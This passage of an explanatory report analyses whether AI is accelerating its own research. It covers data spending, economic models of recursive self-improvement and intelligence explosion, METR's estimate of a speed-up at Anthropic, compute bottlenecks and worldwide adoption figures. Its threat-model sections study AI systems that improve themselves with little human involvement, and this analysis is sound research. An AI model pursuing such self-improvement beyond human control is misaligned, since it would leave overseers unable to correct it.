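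This spending is still small compared with the cost of chips. Mercor's revenue for those six months was about a sixteenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The total is unknown, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are hardly any public estimates of what leading developers spend on data.

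Another source is people's use of AI products. If a programmer accepts one suggestion and rewrites another, the AI developer can train a model to prefer the first. A recording of someone completing a task gives the model a series of steps to imitate. Huxiu puts the price of a single record of user behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and of a complete work recording at about 10,000 yuan. A friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, asked for advice by the founder of one profitable app, suggested giving up the product and selling its data.

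Records of use are often ambiguous, though. A user may accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, or abandon a conversation for reasons unrelated to its quality. The records also show what people already ask AI to do, so they contain few examples of work that models can't yet handle.

### Do more users bring a lasting advantage?

A developer with more users sees more requests and corrections, which could help it build a better product and attract more users. Some evidence supports this within particular products. For example, the coding company Cursor can turn its users' work into training tasks that outsiders would struggle to copy.

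OpenAI's large early lead in users does not seem to have given it a lasting advantage over Anthropic, the other leading developer. Anthropic began 2024 with far less revenue than OpenAI, and presumably far fewer users, but You and Bye show that it had nearly closed the revenue gap by August 2026. Its models now perform about as well as OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a professional programmer's sessions may be worth much more for training than casual conversations.

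Competitors can also buy much of the data they cannot collect themselves. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to a training environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights, so developers have a reason to buy environments that their rivals can also buy. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more customers there, including Chinese developers. Users may matter more for the revenue they bring, which pays for chips and expert data, than for the data they generate.

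### Better data or better algorithms?

A shortage of good data would be more serious if better data has caused much of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that it has. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that matches the skills people test. He admits that he is arguing mostly from experience, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

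*Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while changing the recipe cut it only 3.7-fold. The two gains partly overlapped, since the reported yearly rate for changing both implies a total of about 15-fold, not the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

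This supports Millidge, but only at a small scale. The largest run used 10^19 FLOP, about 59,000 times less than Chinchilla. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to model design were also meant to make larger runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the older collection of pages popular on Reddit, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

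Ho and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree. In their analysis of text prediction, most of the efficiency gains came from needing less data, and few from needing fewer parameters. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, greater data efficiency accounts for 6.4% of the improvement and greater parameter efficiency for 0.8%. Larger models and datasets account for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that data will not become a bottleneck, because algorithms that need less data each year make a fixed stock last longer.

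But as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish between algorithms that learn more from the same text and datasets that contain better text, so their result is compatible with Millidge's claim. The difference matters because developers can filter a fixed collection of web pages only so many times, whereas better algorithms could keep extracting more from it.

Anson Ho has since moved towards Millidge's view. He points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that if efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the modest differences in their design. He still doubts that data explains everything, because some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output.

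Researchers also disagree about what happens when human text runs short. Millidge thinks that having to build exercises for one skill after another is a sign that AGI is further away, since a true AGI would not need them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by letting models learn from interacting with simulations and the real world. Recent results in mathematics and programming support the second view, but answers there can be checked easily and reliably, and nobody has an equally good way to grade research judgement or how engaging a literature course is.

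## Do these trends speed each other up?

AI systems now write code, generate training text and help design chips, so progress in AI helps produce the software, data and hardware that further progress needs. Such feedback is common in technology. Engineers use existing computers to design faster ones, and sales of one generation of chips pay for research on the next. But chip density kept growing at a steady rate only because companies kept increasing their research on it, so the feedback was too weak to speed up progress by itself.

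Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs such as staff and compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues prefer this term because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean that an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help.

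Even with no human researchers, an AI company's progress could slow down if each improvement took more work to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain of acceleration, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The Jones model of research

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. How much researchers discover in a year depends on how many of them there are and how much they have already discovered. For AI, leaving out a constant:

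yearly improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Exponents like these are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input.

Suppose β is 0.6, so the exponent on A is 0.4. After efficiency rises by 1%, the same researchers produce a yearly gain that is 0.4% larger. But efficiency itself is 1% higher, so its percentage growth rate falls by about 0.6%, and only more researchers can restore it. If the exponent were above 1, the growth rate would rise even with a fixed number of researchers. The exponent has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1.

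### Adding AI to the research

The next version of the model lets AI do some of the research. Better algorithms give a more capable model for the same training compute, and the more capable model helps researchers find further algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries from the Jones model:

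total elasticity = (efficiency → discovery) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery)

In the example above, the direct effect is 0.4. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises yearly discoveries by 0.8%. The loop then adds 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8), for a total of 0.8, so progress still slows, though less than it would without AI. If AI became more useful, so that a 1% gain in capability raised yearly discoveries by 1.4%, the loop would add 0.7. The total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

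The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and outside inputs stayed fixed.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | Growth slows |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Growth accelerates |

If the total elasticity is 1.5, the equations imply that efficiency would double infinitely many times within 41 months, and so become infinite. Cunningham and colleagues call this an "intelligence explosion." Nothing physical can grow that way for long, so any real acceleration would eventually level off.

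### Loops through revenue, compute and data

The model so far holds compute and data fixed, but both respond to AI progress. More capable AI systems earn more money, which pays for data and for chips to train the next system, run experiments and run AIs that do research. These feedback loops add to one another, so together they could accelerate progress even if the research loop could not do so alone. Spending revenue on training compute could also accelerate progress without any help from AI in research, if each gain in capability brought in enough money.

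These loops are slower because chips, factories and grid connections take years to build. They can also be stronger for one company than for the whole economy. A company whose revenue jumps can outbid its rivals for existing chips, but the industry has to wait for new ones. Economic output would have to fund a much larger build-out, and AI has so far done little to raise it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Investors have instead financed much of the spending based on what they expect from AI, so this loop depends partly on their confidence.

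### Is the research loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop. They first estimate the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the compute available for experiments each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of research effort went with one doubling of efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

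These figures give the threshold. When efficiency doubles, models gain 4.5 points, and ideas have become so much harder to find that research effort has to double to keep growth steady. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which takes about 15% per point. (The exact figure is 0.154 in natural logarithms, or nearly 17% with compounding.)

The estimate of what each point contributes comes from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point.

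At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by 48%, but acceleration would require a 100% increase. On the model's logarithmic scale, the loop is at 0.56 of that threshold. The same equations imply that, even below the threshold, the loop multiplies the effect of outside growth in staff and compute by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. But progress would slow if outside growth stopped.

The 9% is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence for it. The survey asked about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so even the 16 points are approximate. Staff probably also overestimated their gains. If Claude had in fact only doubled their output, the gain would be about 4% per point and the loop would run at 0.28. The calculation also treats a fourfold rise in staff productivity as a fourfold rise in research effort, although research needs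 chips as well as people. If staff account for a third of research costs, the fourfold gain would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop would run at 0.19.

Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect because it hides any recent increase. Models probably helped researchers much more with the last few points than with the first few, and the loop's current strength depends on the latest gains.

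The result is also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table repeats the calculation with three of those estimates, keeping the 9% and the threefold growth in research effort unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop (1 = threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 23% | 0.4 |
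| 3× | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.2 |

If the highest figure is right, self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. Since companies started running large numbers of coding agents, research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research and weaken the loop.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) offers a rival calibration that divides the research loop differently. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise hold up progress. It also has to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over, or a fixed stock of chips would be spread ever more thinly as tasks are added. Tadepalli estimates a return for each requirement, and both returns must exceed 1.

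The return on taking over tasks is high, at 3.45, but this figure rests on METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Tadepalli extrapolates from just 96 tasks that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. Anthropic has better data. It sorted its model development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals.

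The return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The work AI can do per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, since the simulations reflect only the spread of published estimates. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The two calibrations differ on which part of the loop is weak, but both place the loop close enough to the threshold that plausible errors could put it on either side. Both also depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

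### How much faster does AI make AI research?

Some of the largest estimates of productivity gains from AI come from staff surveys. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and METR's own research had found that people are poor at answering such questions. Repeated surveys can show that staff find each new model more useful, but they are poor evidence of how much faster research is going.

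Counting code is a way to measure AI's contribution without relying on people's impressions. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

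Controlled tests give clearer results on narrower questions. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This is good evidence that AI can beat people at optimisation when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result, but the test doesn't measure whether AI can choose a worthwhile goal.

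Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

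Evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, since every model faced the same situations.

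OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This figure measures compute use rather than research output. Still, research compute is scarce, so the company must believe that the agents are worth more than the experiments it could have run instead. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, OpenAI says it aims to safely build an automated AI researcher. It hopes to do so by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits in the same post that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

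### Did Anthropic's progress double?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the most direct evidence on the overall pace of progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall estimate, which allows for more than the statistical error in the scores, as a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times.

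METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thinks they cannot explain why it has lasted so long. This attribution is harder to assess than the speed-up itself because the study compares one company before and after a date, without a similar company that did not use AI as a control, and because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. The scores also cover only skills that are easy to test.

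Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling the research because, as Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, AI assistance does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of past growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. By a rough calculation, if the same share applied to Anthropic's scores and the contribution of compute had not changed, algorithmic progress must have roughly tripled to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

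Even a tripling is far below what Anthropic's staff reported. Users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or other parts of the research, such as waiting for experiments, may now limit its pace. The published data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, although The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

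These results are newer than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and they suggest a stronger loop. By that calibration, a doubling of research productivity meets the threshold if it comes from a gain of 4.5 points or less on the capability index. The latest doubling would therefore qualify if the newest internal model is within 4.5 points of Mythos 5, although self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research effort. Faster progress also doesn't prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because a loop below the threshold can double or triple the pace while staff and compute keep growing, as both have at Anthropic.

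### AI-designed chips and algorithms

AI developers already use some discoveries made by AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Genewein and colleagues also credit AI with faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in a neural network, and with improved circuits for production chips.

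Savings like these are stronger evidence than a survey because engineers can measure them on a working system. But they are small compared with the other trends. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a 1% saving equals a little over two days of that growth. One success also doesn't show how many more such savings remain.

AI can help design better chips, which then help build better AI, but this feedback loop is much slower than the one for algorithms. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, while a better circuit has to wait for the next generation of chips, which factories must make with the same limited supplies of memory, packaging and wafers.

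### Can researchers do without more compute?

The main reason to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run an experiment.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace extra compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

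Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If research is treated as a simple choice between compute and staff, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that one can easily replace the other. But frontier models also grew, so each realistic experiment needed more compute. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

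The data are too poor to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute for only one company in one year, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

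Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about getting around the limit. It argues that AI systems able to fully automate their own development could produce dramatically better ones within months on fixed hardware. It finds plausible workarounds for both the limited number of experiments that can run at once and the months needed to train each generation. It might also be a long time before compute limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that software progress could accelerate until compute ran short, and that there is no good estimate of how far it would get first.

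### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original research paper to add up the operations in its experiments and record the speed of the hardware.

Many of the discoveries took little computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, some 15,000 times less than training Chinchilla. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a method for splitting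 a model across processors, on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with a cap of eight H100s. This suggests that a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic research without stopping it. Researchers short of compute would also have found ways to use less, so a cap might have prevented fewer of these discoveries than the estimates imply.

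But half the innovations may not account for half the progress, since the study counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments and later tests to confirm that an idea works in large models. The University of Chicago review found that the biggest advances had needed a lot of compute. Barnett's study covers only pre-training in open-weight models, so it provides little evidence about recent progress in reinforcement learning.

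The compute needed to develop innovations is also rising. Among those that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than falling prices can explain. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's entire training run, and around 1,000 H100s. A developer with a million or more H100-equivalents would need only about a thousandth of its capacity for this. The leading companies could run many such experiments at once, though perhaps not enough to occupy a very large staff of AI researchers.

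Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found better algorithms. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, as the comparison of transformers with older networks suggests. If hardware stayed fixed, AI researchers might keep discovering methods that nobody had enough compute to use fully. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to grow, and that under a lasting shortage they might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

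### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others, so any acceleration could soon fade. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 days. If AI makes one step ten times faster, the total falls from 100 days to 55. Making that step another ten times faster saves only 4.5 more days, and the total cannot fall below 50 days unless the other step also gets faster. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

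METR found signs of such a limit in a test on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contestants' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result comes from a single run, and newer agents may do better. It still contrasts usefully with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, because skilled people had already found many of the easy improvements to NanoGPT, whereas a person could make Anthropic's program four times faster in a day.

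An acceleration could also last but remain narrow. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, not at running a business, caring for patients or judging an essay. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid gains first in software, games, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and slower progress elsewhere. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster while economic growth hardly changed, and revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for more chips.

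The doubling at Anthropic could be an early case of this, since METR measured it with tests that are easy to score. Leading models still fell short of the standard for employees on Epoch AI's own research work, which involves choosing what matters and noticing when a result makes no sense. But gains on easily scored tasks could spread to other work. A system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to let a model keep learning after its release. Either discovery would help with work that nobody can grade automatically.

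## How quickly do people around the world take up AI?

AI revenue can keep growing only if more people use the models or use them for more work. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly one in five people of working age used a generative AI product, less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history and estimates that more than 1.2 billion people used it in under three years.

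Misra, Wang and colleagues report in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its release and had 400 million by February 2025. AI spread this fast mainly because people already owned the equipment. The expensive chips are in a data centre, so a chatbot user needs only a phone or a browser, whereas electric light required a cable to the house and wiring in the walls. When the developer improves the model, users get the new version without buying anything. A company can also add a model to software it already rents from a cloud provider.

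### What people need before they can use AI

The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) uses a broader measure and finds that nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy, which include electricity, an internet connection, a device and some digital skills.

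The table shows how these requirements differ between richer countries, which Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) calls the Global North, and poorer ones, the Global South. The labels are loose; the North includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*

| | Global North | Global South |
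|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 31% of connected people in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its connected people used AI at their present rate, its overall rate of AI use would be about 21%, which would close roughly half of the gap with the North. This is probably an upper limit, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated, so a smaller share of them would use AI.

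Interest in AI is high where people can get online. Among the countries for which they had separate estimates, Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 with the lowest internet access. On average, 23% of connected people there used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used it, but 34% of those with internet access did.

People in richer countries also tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI use and their economic output per person (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Infobae's *La nueva brecha digital en Centroamérica* (2026) lists unstable electricity and the cost of advanced tools among the obstacles in Central America. The AI boom has also caused a memory shortage, which is making the cheapest phones scarcer, and many people in poorer countries rely on those phones to get online.

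Language support may explain some of the fastest growth. In South Korea, AI use rose from 25.9% of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, while in the United States it rose from 26.3% to 33.0%. Microsoft links the Korean rise to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Models also improved in Japanese. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English on a general-knowledge test, while GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other on a harder test. The language explanation is fairly convincing because English speakers also got the newer models' image generation and better reasoning, yet use in the United States grew more slowly. Speakers of many African languages have benefited less, because those languages are still poorly represented in models and training data, according to IT-Online's *SA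 holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026).

### The gap between richer and poorer countries

The next table combines Microsoft's earlier figures with the second-quarter results in Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
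| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft warns, but mostly because the North started higher. The two groups' rates have grown by almost the same percentage, with the North's rate 1.75 times the South's at the start of the series and 1.78 times at the end. The South's latest figure, 16.2%, is still well below the North's from the first half of 2025, so the South is more than a year behind. The exact delay is unknown because the North passed 16.2% before the series began.

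The share of working-age people worldwide who use AI is rising by about one percentage point a quarter. At that pace, it would reach half in about eight years. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once few potential users remain, so the pace may not stay constant.

Differences between individual countries are much larger. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* ranks the United Arab Emirates first in the second quarter with 73.3%, ahead of Singapore with 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway follow at just under 50%. The 70.1% reported for the Emirates in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) is the first-quarter figure. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranks only 21st.

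People in the South and North also use AI for different things. In Microsoft's analysis of conversations with its Copilot assistant, help with schoolwork was 32.3% more common in the South than worldwide, and learning new skills was 29.2% more common. People in the North more often asked for advice or researched products they might buy. Blu Radio attributes the difference partly to the South's younger population.

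### How good are these estimates?

Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the usage data that computers send back automatically, mainly from machines running Windows. Misra and colleagues give the basic formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

Suppose 40% of the tracked users in a country use AI and half the population has a computer. Then 20% of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers there, Misra and colleagues assume that 20% of the population uses AI on a phone. They also assume that the two groups overlap only by chance, so they add the two figures and subtract 20% of 20%, or 4%, to get 36%. If exactly the same people used AI on both devices, the correct figure would be 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than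 they assume, but they expect only a slight overestimate.

Microsoft cannot see what users do if they decline to share their data. Where unusually few people share it, as in parts of Europe, the researchers blend the local result with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, its own data count for half of the estimate. This lowers the estimates for some high-use countries.

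The measure counts a single visit to any of 19 AI tools the same as daily use, so it doesn't measure how intensively people use AI. The researchers exclude people who are active for less than 90 minutes a month, but this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just AI use, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Other gaps make the estimates too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the estimates leave out AI features inside other software. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* adds that they only partly capture Apple devices.

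An independent survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, almost twice Microsoft's figure of 28.3% for the second half of that year. The survey covers every kind of device, but it relies on respondents' memories and their own idea of what counts as AI. The true figure could be well above Microsoft's. Microsoft's data are more useful for tracking changes within a country than for measuring the level of use, as long as the errors stay roughly constant.

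China is the largest uncertainty. Microsoft put use there at 16.4% in early 2026, based on limited data. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, had already counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. If 36.5% of China's working-age people used AI, Microsoft's world figure for early 2026 would be nearly 4 points higher. The figure for the Global South, which includes China, would rise by between 4 and 5 points, closing more than a third of the gap with the North. The two organizations count users differently, so their figures aren't interchangeable, but the reported gap between richer and poorer countries depends a good deal on which is more accurate.

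### Why do bills rise when prices fall?

AI models improve so quickly that comparing prices over time makes sense only at a fixed level of performance. Researchers choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. *The Price of Progress* estimated that this price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and recent estimates go as high as 13-fold. At those rates, work that costs $100 today would cost $8 to $20 in a year and $0.60 to $4 in two years. Developers can therefore afford to give away performance that was recently expensive, which helps AI spread to people who would not pay for a subscription.

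Total spending rises anyway, partly because many customers move to the newest model, which can do work that the old one could not do at any price. They also use far more tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens written, a 500-token answer costs 2 cents. An agent that writes five million tokens while working on a large program costs $200, plus the cost of everything it reads, though this may be much less than a programmer's wages for the same job.

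The elasticity of demand measures how much use rises when prices fall. If a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%, total spending goes up. For example, if the price of a given performance falls fivefold in a year while spending on it triples, use grows 15-fold. If the price falls 13-fold, use grows 39-fold. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August, but actual use may have grown less than in these examples, because part of the extra money pays for better models.

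Prices might not keep falling this fast, because the chip shortage has made AI chips more expensive to rent. Better algorithms and smaller models can offset higher hardware costs, but a long shortage would give developers less reason to pass on the savings.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that individuals can start using a chatbot in minutes, but organisations may need years to benefit from it. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades.

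Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a more capable method, companies turn it into useful products, people begin to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Invention can speed up without organisations changing any faster, because each step has its own obstacles.

Unreliability is one obstacle to adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already recognised. Errors like this can do harm before anyone discovers them, and regulation and legal liability slow adoption further in medicine and other high-risk fields.

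Even reliable technology can bring little benefit until people reorganise their work. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed management and training. The economist Paul David found that this took about forty years from the opening of the first central power station. More powerful motors would not have removed the need to rebuild the factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more capable AI will not remove the need to reorganise work.

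The main objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it can learn existing procedures, so the company doesn't have to write new ones first. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower rivals. Still, someone has to decide which records an agent may see, check its work and take responsibility for its mistakes, which takes time even if the agent does everything else well.

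### How deeply have organisations adopted AI?

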